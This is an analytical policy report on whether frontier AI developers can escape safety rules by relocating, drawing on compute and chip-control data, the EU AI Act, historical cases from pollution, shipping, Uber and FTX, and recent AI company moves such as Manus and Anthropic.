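Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates from customs records and other data that 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

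These figures describe where chips are located, not who owns them. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, across all locations. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts the positions that countries hold in the AI supply chain. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine, but only one involves work done in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts work for four. Neither a company's home country nor the location of its operations is enough on its own to give a government control.

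Existing data centres tie the industry to its current locations less than their size suggests. Global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. At that rate, all the chips running today would make up about 30% of the total in a year and 9% in two. The industry could therefore shift to another country fairly quickly if companies built their new data centres there. So far they have favoured the United States instead, and its share of new compute is higher than its share since 2022.

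That trend does not settle whether regulation affects where developers locate, because they may be staying partly for light rules they would otherwise seek abroad.

**Electricity.** Speed of construction explains much of the pattern. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes a financial model of data centres in different countries. In the model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. Losing the usual state tax breaks costs about 60% as much as the delay. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest because large projects get power fastest there, and Germany ranks lowest because large projects wait longest for power there.

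This makes relocating to avoid a safety rule look unprofitable. If the cost of delay grows in proportion to size, a 1,000-megawatt data centre would lose more than $5 billion by starting a year late. A developer that moved to save $250 million on each training run but waited an extra year for power would need to complete 20 runs to recover the loss. The same calculation can favour leaving, though, if power takes longer to get at home. With a one-year delay, the United States falls to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. So a shortage of power at home, which was Anthropic's complaint, is a more believable reason to leave than a testing requirement.

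A company that finds a site with power still needs chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, chip production was limiting new compute by 2026, so a developer building abroad would have to compete for a limited supply. Huawei is not yet much of an alternative. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The US government controls exports of advanced chips, which lets it influence where large data centres are built and withhold chips as a penalty.

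US restrictions can also apply to finished models. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 they cut off European access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for several weeks. Toma, a business consultant, argues that "moving a company does not necessarily move its dependencies". A developer that moved its offices to Europe would still rely on American chips and, in most cases, American cloud companies, which supply about 70% of Europe's cloud market.

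Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that America's largest technology companies expect to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Few host governments could replace backers of that size. Researchers are more mobile than data centres, but each one decides separately whether to move. A developer that leaves California for the Gulf may lose its best people to rivals in California.

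### How EU law reaches developers abroad

Even if a developer overcame these obstacles and moved, it would want to keep its customers, so market-access rules such as the EU's AI Act would still apply to it. Before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, a company based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the model's technical documents and deals with regulators. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, a threat that works best against companies that earn revenue in Europe.

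The Act's copyright provision deals with arbitrage directly. EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has opted out. A provider must have a policy for identifying and respecting those opt-outs, and according to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the training takes place. A developer that trains in a country with looser copyright law would still need the policy to sell in Europe. However, the preamble helps courts interpret the Act but is not binding like its articles. A duty to have a policy is also narrower than a ban on selling models trained on protected works.

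Ordinary copyright law is much easier to escape. Getty Images sued the British company Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

| What the developer does | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|
| Trains in a lax country and sells the model in the EU | The full duties for that model, including the copyright policy |
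| Moves its headquarters out of the EU but keeps selling there | The same duties, and usually an EU representative |
| Bars EU use in its licence, but a European firm builds the model into a product | On the Commission's reading, the European firm takes on the provider's duties |
| Uses the model only inside the company, outside the EU | Largely nothing |

Rules of this kind can change what companies do in the rest of the world. Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" and set out the conditions for it in her 2020 book of that name:

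- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- Regulators have the skill and powers to enforce the rules.
- The government is willing to make the rules strict.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers.
- Companies find it cheaper to make one product for everyone than separate versions.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions well. European users will not move abroad to avoid safety-testing rules for chatbots, and few developers would pay for a second giant training run to produce a separate European model. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of the EU's rules to spread, especially through large American technology companies. A company is more likely to apply a rule worldwide if complying means changing the model early in its development, since it would otherwise have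 to build two. Respecting copyright opt-outs requires such an early change, whereas a company can add labels to AI-generated pictures for European users alone.

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote before ChatGPT came out and before the EU had finished the AI Act. The EU has since postponed some of its rules, so its enforcement and its willingness to be strict now look less certain. Toma also doubts that the Brussels effect will work for AI, because Europe lacks the infrastructure. But the effect depends on Europe's customers, and a company can want to sell to them even if all its data centres are outside Europe. Europe's dependence on American compute does, however, give Washington a way to press the EU to soften its rules.

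Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple withheld its AI features from iPhones in the EU that year, blaming EU competition rules, and introduced them in 2025. A company that withholds a product loses sales, which is why Bradford's argument depends on the market being large. Withholding a product can also turn European users against the rule. If a model is dangerous enough to cause damage across borders, Europeans remain exposed to it even if the company doesn't sell it to them.

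### Where the ties are weaker

Market-access rules are weakest for models that a developer never sells. A company can use its most capable model to write code, run experiments and help build the next one without releasing it. The AI Act's preamble exempts a model used for purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The rules are less clear when a company uses an unreleased model to train a smaller one, a practice called distillation, and sells only the smaller one in Europe. The smaller model would have to comply, but the company could argue that the stronger one never entered the market. The rules where the developer works matter much more for such a model than the rules where it sells, so regulatory arbitrage is a more serious concern.

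New data centres are also giving developers more places to choose from. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects announced in countries such as the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for Europe by 2031. Malaysia, Australia and Japan are planning smaller projects. Announced projects are often delayed or cancelled, and the forecast puts only about 11% of the world's 2031 compute outside the United States, China and Europe. That would still be twice Europe's share, and a single training run needs only a small part of the world's total.

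A developer may not need to build its own facilities, because it can rent computing power. According to Epoch AI, US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, subject to limits on use and checks against sanctions lists. A Chinese company can therefore already train on advanced chips that it could not lawfully import. Smuggling further weakens the tie between a developer's location and its access to chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

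A company that rents computing power abroad is still within reach of at least one government. If an American cloud company owns the data centre in the Gulf, the US government can give orders to the owner. It may have little interest in using that power for safety, however, since it designed its chip controls mainly to keep computing power from rivals.

Changes in how developers train models could also make frontier development easier to move. The largest training runs have needed tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, so they have taken place in a few enormous data centres. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that progress may come to depend less on these runs and more on methods such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. More companies could then reach the frontier, and governments would find it harder to know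 whom to watch. The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is based on the computing used in training, so it could miss abilities that come from computing done later.

Some newer training methods are also easier to divide between data centres. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Separate data centres can run the attempts and send back only the results, so a developer could do part of the work on rented chips in a country with looser rules and keep the rest at home.

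Caputo wrote in January 2025, when several laboratories were reportedly disappointed with their latest giant training runs. Spending since then does not suggest that frontier developers need less compute overall. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026. Small countries with a few thousand chips are therefore still unlikely to host frontier development on their own, but they could host part of it.

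## What happened in other industries when rules differed between places

Factory owners, shipowners and financial firms have had much longer than AI developers, who have had only a few years, to move away from strict rules. Their record gives some support to both sides of the debate over whether such rules drive companies away. Most heavy industry stayed where it was, but more than half of the world's shipping capacity is now registered under flags open to foreign owners. Uber trucked its self-driving cars out of California the day after it lost the right to run them there.

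### Polluting factories

According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules push dirty production into countries with looser ones. For a long time, economists found little evidence of this. Some even found that industries with high pollution costs were leading exporters.

Levinson and Taylor (2008) argue in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* that the usual measure of strictness can hide production moving abroad. Most researchers used the share of its value added that an industry spent on pollution control, but that share depends on which factories stay open. Suppose the clean half of an industry spends 1% and the dirty half spends 9%, for an average of 5%. New rules double both figures, the dirty half closes, and its customers import instead. The industry's average has now fallen to the clean half's 2% while its imports have risen, so strict rules appear to keep production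 at home.

Countries also trade for reasons unrelated to regulation. The United States bought many pollution-heavy goods from Canada, probably because Canada is rich in natural resources, and bought cleaner, labour-intensive goods from Mexico. Comparing industries at a single moment would therefore make Canada, not Mexico, look like the pollution haven.

Levinson and Taylor studied American trade with Mexico and Canada in about 130 industries from 1977 to 1986. They compared each industry with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between industries, such as mineral deposits. In this comparison, a 1% rise in pollution control costs was associated with a 0.2% rise in net imports from Mexico and a 0.4% rise from Canada.

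Imports could still change the measured costs, so Levinson and Taylor needed something that affected an industry's regulation but not its trade. American states set much of the country's environmental policy, and local incomes and pollution influence how strict they are. Levinson and Taylor therefore predicted each industry's costs from incomes in the states where it had been concentrated in 1977, and from the pollution that other industries produced there. The estimates rose to 0.4% for Mexico and 0.6% for Canada.

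For the average industry, this meant $14 million of extra net imports from Mexico and $79 million from Canada, or roughly a tenth of the growth in trade over the period. The effect was noticeable but did not amount to a mass relocation of industry. Its size is uncertain because the method failed a standard statistical check on whether its predictors were valid.

*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed the later research and found mostly small effects, concentrated in a few sectors. In one study of 42 countries, a 10% wider gap in energy prices between two trading partners raised imports by 0.2%. Findings on where companies build new plants were less consistent and varied a good deal with the data and method.

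Some of the largest effects in the review involve moves over short distances. Within New York State, counties under stricter federal air-quality rules attracted nearly 63% fewer relocating plants than other counties. A company that moves to the next county can keep its suppliers, workers and customers, so the difference in rules matters more. Rules might likewise matter more when AI developers choose between two countries with equally good access to chips and power.

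Averages also hide the few industries that do move. Ederington, Levinson and Minier found that the industries with the highest pollution costs tended to be the least mobile, so many companies with a strong reason to leave could not easily do so. Among polluting industries that could move, higher costs increased imports.

The recycling of used car batteries, a major source of lead pollution, moved quickly from the United States to Mexico after their rules diverged. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in the air to a tenth of the old level, while Mexico kept its limit unchanged. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* that American exports of used batteries to Mexico had quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, while it fell by about 2% at comparable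 plants.

The pollution harmed people in Mexico. Within two miles of the recycling plants, the share of babies with low birthweight started at 9.5% and rose by 2 percentage points relative to areas slightly farther away. In government hospitals that mainly serve poorer families, it started at 12.8% and rose by 4.8 points.

Complying in the United States would not have been very expensive. Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate of $9.6 million a year in total for 14 American plants. But companies could avoid that cost without moving a factory, because Mexico already had recycling plants and batteries are easy to ship. Mexico introduced its own rule for recycling plants in January 2015, six years after the American change.

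Recent studies disagree about whether carbon prices cause production to move. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, compared French manufacturers covered by the EU's carbon market with similar firms outside it. The covered firms cut their emissions by 14% in the market's first phase, from 2005 to 2007, and by 16% in the second, from 2008 to 2012. They mainly invested in cleaner production, with no detectable loss of output or jobs and no sign of outsourcing. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Production Leakage*, found that imports of carbon-heavy goods rose by 14.2% after countries introduced carbon taxes.

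One possible reason for the difference is that French manufacturers received most of their permits free. Colmer and colleagues argue that free permits should not affect how much a firm pollutes, since it can sell any it doesn't use. But they make it cheaper to stay in business in Europe. A government could use a similar subsidy to keep an AI developer from leaving while still requiring safety tests.

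South Asia's exports of some pollution-heavy goods have grown, which fits the idea of a pollution haven, but the pattern weakened when Saleem and Gozgor (2026) tested it industry by industry in *Concerns about green regulation pushing industry to pollution havens may be overstated*. They also warn that a company can respond to strict rules by delaying investment at home, without moving anything. An AI developer could likewise keep its existing data centres and build the next one abroad.

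### Ships under foreign flags

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country, whose government is responsible for enforcing safety and labour rules on board. Some countries run open registries, which accept ships from foreign owners with few conditions. Critics call these flags of convenience, because an owner can choose one for its low taxes, cheap crews or weak enforcement.

Shipowners have used this freedom widely. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had 46.5% of the world's shipping capacity on their registers in January 2025, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* reports that the ten largest open registries together have 55%. Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025, but only 562 of them flew the Greek flag, To Vima reported from UNCTAD's figures.

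The harm often fell on countries that had no say over the ship. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil along the French coast. European governments could not make Liberia regulate more strictly, but they could control which ships used their ports. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate inspections of foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control.

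Port inspectors check ships against international safety conventions and can detain a ship with serious defects until the owner repairs them. Each day of detention costs the owner money. Inspectors check ships more often if their flag has a poor record, and a ship that is detained repeatedly can lose access to the region's ports. Inspectors also apply the conventions to ships whose flag state never signed them, so owners gain no advantage in port by registering a ship in such a country.

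Port inspections gave registries a reason to compete on quality. An owner will pay less for a flag that brings delays, and Liberia and the Marshall Islands now have good inspection records in Europe. Under the Paris agreement on port inspections, the share of inspections that ended in detention fell from about 9% in 2000 to about 3% in 2019. Stricter international standards and changes in how ships were selected for inspection also contributed to the fall. Still, safety improved while ships stayed under foreign flags, and governments only needed to enforce common standards where the ships did business.

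The system is less effective against owners who can avoid strict ports. UNCTAD material republished by Marina Civil describes a "shadow fleet" of mostly older tankers, often poorly maintained and uninsured, that evades sanctions. Some small registries have reportedly grown quickly by accepting these ships. Other ships falsely claim a country's flag. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport* (2025) lists fraudulent registration among the problems that the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, is trying to solve.

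### Uber's self-driving cars

Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco in December 2016 without the permit California required. The company argued that it didn't need one because a person sat in each car ready to take over, Fortune (2016) reported. California disagreed and revoked the registrations of all 16 cars, according to Automotive Fleet's *Uber ends self-driving pilot in San Francisco*.

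Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, promptly offered Uber "open arms and wide open roads", Somerville and Sage reported in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*. The cars left by truck on December 22, the day after Uber announced that California had revoked their registrations. Uber already had operations in Arizona and would not say whether it had planned the tests before the dispute, so regulation may not have been the only reason for the move. But Uber could have complied with California's rules. It obtained a permit there in March 2017, and by January 2019 the state had approved 62 permits for tests with a person in the car.

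On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The person in the driver's seat was looking at her phone, Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking, and Uber's software was designed not to brake in an emergency if braking could only soften the crash.

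The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its operators. Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked whether they were paying attention. The contributing factors also included the victim's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and "insufficient oversight" by Arizona's transport department. When Uber arrived, Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing. It required only that someone, inside or outside the car, could direct it if necessary.

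California's rules might not have prevented the death. They required companies to train operators, test first in controlled conditions, and report crashes and each time the automated system disengaged. The conditions the investigators list did not require a second person in the car or forbid Uber to switch off Volvo's automatic braking. The investigators also noted that nobody had thoroughly studied whether state rules made testing safer. The crash shows that a company took serious risks in a state that barely checked them, but it doesn't show that the move caused the death.

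Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. Uber resumed testing in Pennsylvania that December with two people in each car, a top speed of 25 miles per hour and Volvo's automatic braking switched on. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018 and found that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Pennsylvania had meanwhile written guidance for testers, and officials said the crash had strongly influenced it.

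Arizona had not tightened its rules for other companies by November 2019, even though the victim died on its own roads. A government whose AI developers mainly endangered people abroad would have even less reason to act after an accident.

### FTX's move to the Bahamas

FTX, then one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in September 2021. The Bahamas had passed a law for digital-asset businesses in 2020, while Hong Kong was planning to limit exchanges to professional investors. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, praised the Bahamian rules but also complained about Hong Kong's long quarantines for travellers. The company had only a few hundred employees, and its customers could keep using the same website.

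FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their money and about $8 billion was missing. The exchange had been passing customers' deposits to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Most of the customers who lost access to their money lived outside the Bahamas. The Bahamian regulator froze the local company's assets only after the run on the exchange had begun. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

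Prosecutors traced the misuse of deposits to 2019, before FTX left Hong Kong, so the move did not start the fraud. Hong Kong's regulators had also failed to catch it. Japan protected customers better. Its law required exchanges serving Japanese customers to keep those customers' assets separate from their own. Customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary could withdraw their money from February 2023, while most others had to wait until at least 2025. Japan's rule protected people regardless of where FTX had its headquarters, as a market-access rule is meant to do.

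### Which features predict flight

Three features make a company more likely to leave: its assets are easy to move, complying at home is expensive, and it can keep its customers after it leaves. The table shows how they apply to these industries and to frontier AI.

| Activity | Ease of moving | Burden avoided by moving | Customers kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cement and steel | Low | Moderate | Usually | Mixed evidence, mostly small effects |
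| Battery recycling | High, with plants already in Mexico | Modest | Yes | Exports quadrupled in six years |
| Ship registration | Very high | Taxes, labour and safety costs | Yes, if the ship passes port inspections | Over half of world capacity in open registries |
| Uber's tests | Very high | Permit and reporting | Not needed for testing | Cars left the next day |
| FTX's headquarters | High | Limits on customers | Mostly | Moved in 2021 |
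| AI training in a new data centre abroad | Low | Small under current rules | Yes, outside strict markets | Depends on future rules |
| AI training on rented chips abroad | Fairly high, if enough chips are available | Small under current rules | Yes, outside strict markets | Depends on future rules |

Uber and FTX are famous partly because their stories ended badly, so they are poor evidence of how often companies flee. The pollution studies are better evidence because they also count the companies that stayed.

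Some parts of a frontier AI business are easier to move than others. A developer could move its headquarters almost as easily as FTX did, but a giant data centre is tied to its site much as a steelworks is. Renting chips abroad is more like sending used batteries to Mexico for recycling, because the facility already exists. Counting how many AI companies relocate would miss these rentals, just as counting closed American factories would have missed many of the batteries going to Mexico.

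**Access to customers.** If a government regulates only training on its own territory, frontier AI developers can train elsewhere and still sell to customers there. A market-access rule like Japan's is much harder to avoid this way. Experience with port inspections suggests that a group of large markets could raise standards even if many developers settled in lax countries.

But regulators cannot identify a dangerous model as reliably as an inspector can spot a corroded hull. A developer can also benefit from a model it never sells, while a ship must enter a port to earn money there.

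**Cost of complying.** American manufacturers in Levinson and Taylor's study spent an average of 1.2% of value added on pollution control, and the 20 most burdened industries spent 4.8%. Most production did not move. Scott Alexander puts the cost of AI safety rules at 1% of training costs, which is a different measure from value added but a similarly light burden. Even a modest cost can push work elsewhere when moving is cheap, as the battery recyclers show.

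A government that ordered a developer to stop a training run would give it a much stronger incentive to move, because the developer would lose the whole project rather than 1% of its budget. The pollution studies provide little evidence about burdens that large. Uber's response to losing its registrations is a closer comparison. A developer might also move if another country had enough chips available and its own government allowed it to leave.

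## AI developers that moved, or were invited to move, between countries

The few AI companies that moved between countries in 2025 and 2026, or that a foreign government invited to move, were mostly reacting to investment rules, chip controls, copyright law or a dispute with their own government. Their cases are still relevant to safety because a developer trying to avoid a safety rule would move in the same ways, and its home government could use the same powers to stop it.

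### Manus leaves Beijing

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. Butterfly Effect, a company with Chinese founders, released it in March 2025. In one demonstration, it opened a file of job applications, scored them and wrote a report ranking the candidates. Manus ran largely on models other companies had trained, so Butterfly Effect was not a frontier developer.

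Manus's troubles began with American rules that largely bar US investors from funding Chinese AI. In 2025 the US Treasury raised questions about $75 million that Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, had invested in the company. Manus moved to Singapore almost immediately afterwards, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). Gordon (2026) points out in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that a Singaporean identity could also have helped Manus get Nvidia chips that the United States restricts. So Manus probably left China mainly to escape American rules.

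Manus moved its headquarters and founders, cut its Chinese workforce and turned to customers abroad. But two affiliated companies in Beijing remained active and had not been legally separated from the technology, according to TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026). The Singapore company that operates Manus had been registered since 2023, based on the registration number given in Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*.

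Beijing reportedly approved the move. Then, on December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta in a deal worth about $2 billion, and Meta said that Manus would close its Chinese operations. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus* records that China's commerce ministry announced a review on January 8. The authorities also barred two of the founders from leaving China, according to a *Financial Times* report that Gordon cites.

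On April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition of Manus and told the parties to cancel it. According to the state broadcaster CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026), the notice said the decision followed Chinese law, but lawyers have had to infer the commission's reasoning.

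*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) gives the fullest account of the case. Since 2021, China has required foreign investors to notify the government before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, including "key technologies". The rules cover indirect investments and count influence over a company's staff or technology as control. Regulators consider where engineers developed the technology, where the key people come from and whose data the system depends on, not just where the holding company is located. By those measures, Manus was still Chinese. Separate rules require a licence to export core AI algorithms and a security assessment before certain data leaves China. TechNode reports that the parties did not follow these procedures.

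Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under the 2021 rules. Kam (2026), in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge*, lists "regulatory-arbitrage risk" among Beijing's concerns. A sale can hide a company's Chinese connection from customers while its value still depends on Chinese engineers, research and data. Beijing also worried about losing talent, and in March it had warned other AI founders against taking their talent abroad.

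Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" but did not fight the order. Meta earns billions of dollars a year from advertising in China, Semafor notes, and two of the seller's founders could not leave the country. Beijing therefore had leverage over both the American buyer and the Singaporean seller.

Undoing the deal took months. Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team, and investors had received their money. In June, Manus's early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August, according to Stanciuc's *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (2026), Manus told users that it would leave Meta and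 that the law required it to delete some data created since the day it announced the sale. By early September it was operating independently under its founders again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

A government can order a company to return shares and delete files, but Meta's engineers will still know what they learned from their new colleagues. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, considers this secondary. She says Beijing wanted to set a precedent so that entrepreneurs would ask permission before taking sensitive know-how abroad (Forster and Kua, 2026, *How China block of AI deal could stop 'Singapore-washing'*).

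### Whether "Singapore-washing" is over

"Singapore-washing" is the practice of basing a Chinese company in Singapore to make it look less Chinese. Wendy Chang of MERICS, a German research institute on China, told Forster and Kua that companies do it for foreign funding, looser regulation and a more global image. Beijing had tolerated the practice, and Chang called the Manus case "a major turning point".

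After the order, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, and two other Chinese AI companies were considering unwinding their overseas holding structures, according to a report by The Information that Semafor cites. China then announced new restrictions on outbound investment, which took effect on July 1 (Lim and Loo, 2026, *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*).

Others think Manus handled its departure badly. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, told Semafor that a company should build up its Singapore operation deliberately and that Manus had left it to the last minute. Manus agreed to be sold to Meta less than six months after leaving China, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought anyone familiar with the risks would have expected the sale to anger Beijing.

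The timing favours this second view. If Beijing did approve the move, it was objecting to a large American technology company buying the business. The case is then strong evidence that a government can undo a sale to a company from a rival power, but much weaker evidence that it can stop a company from relocating.

The Manus case may also encourage founders to leave China earlier, which Beijing did not intend. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Forster and Kua that founders must now either stay in China or genuinely relocate sooner. Gordon expects that some will set up abroad from the beginning. China had leverage over Manus because of the people, data and technology that the company had built up there, and it would have much less leverage over a company founded in Singapore. A safety regulator would have the same difficulty with founders who leave early. However, a start-up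 that has built nothing poses no danger, and it would still have to find the chips for frontier work in its new home.

### Britain and Austria court Anthropic

Anthropic clashed with the US government because it wanted stricter limits on its technology than the government did, and refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which restricts how other military suppliers can work with it, according to The National. A court temporarily blocked the designation.

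British officials drafted proposals for Anthropic to have a larger London office and a second stock market listing there, according to Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*, which draws on the *Financial Times*. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, reportedly wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, encouraging the company to expand. In April, Anthropic announced London offices with space for 800 people, up to four times its staff there, but kept its headquarters in San Francisco.

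Rowan Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British think tank, told The National that Anthropic's British expansion could be a political signal to the Trump administration and that the dispute could have sped it up. But Wilkinson also pointed to low corporation tax and a good supply of researchers, and thought Anthropic would probably have expanded in the next few years anyway. OpenAI was not a party to the dispute, but it announced the same week that it would more than double its British workforce, which supports the commercial explanation.

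In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, on national security grounds, that foreigners could no longer use its two strongest models. Anthropic could not sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone outside the United States, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*.

Austria responded by asking the EU to host Anthropic. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, proposing that Europe explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values, but did not explain how the company could move, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*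 (2026). He acknowledged that people would doubt this was possible.

The two governments could offer customers, money and some distance from Washington. Neither advertised looser safety rules. Britain's AI Security Institute was already testing Anthropic's Mythos model and had warned publicly that the model could attack weakly protected systems. An Anthropic executive named British institutions' understanding of AI safety as an attraction.

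Moving to the EU might also have added little to Anthropic's regulatory burden, because the AI Act already covered the models it sold there. Rules that depend on where a model is sold, rather than where its developer is based, reduce both the benefit of leaving a strict country and the added burden of moving to one.

Expanding or moving abroad would probably have given Anthropic less independence from the US government than it seemed. A bigger London office gave the company no protection in June, because the order bound the American company that controlled the models. A full move would have required at least the tolerance of the US government, which had just shown it was willing to restrict Anthropic's dealings with foreigners. Anthropic would also still have needed American chips if it had moved to Vienna.

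According to Toma, Europe lost access to Fable 5, one of the two models, for several weeks. Anthropic stayed in the United States and later signed the White House accord.

### Chinese developers and chips in South-East Asia

Chinese companies' use of data centres in South-East Asia comes closest to textbook regulatory arbitrage. A Chinese developer that cannot lawfully import advanced American chips could rent them in Malaysia, control them over the internet and bring the finished model home. Only the computing would move abroad, while the developer's headquarters, researchers and customers would stay in China.

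Renting chips is different from smuggling them into China, but investigators can struggle to tell the two apart. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. When Indonesian officials raided its local subsidiary, they found server racks without the chips, which suggests that nobody had ever installed them there.

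At an assumed $40,000 per chip, $7.5 billion would buy almost 190,000 chips, which is a lot even compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents. But the figure measures shipments, so it is weak evidence of how much training Chinese companies have done in South-East Asia.

The US government tightened its rules in stages. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US agency that runs export controls, told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies headquartered in China, even when the chips were going to another country. The guidance did not address data centres owned by companies based elsewhere that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

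The agency addressed that case in November with a rule intended to prevent companies from getting round chip controls through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19 and has two main parts, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains in detail.

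Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The largest training runs have used tens of thousands of chips, so a Chinese company could rent only a small fraction of the chips needed for a run that size before the rule applied.

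The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so an operator can't avoid it just by dividing a Chinese customer's chips between several sites. It also covers chips that an operator bought for one purpose and later switched to serving Chinese customers. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

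Second, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, countries the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

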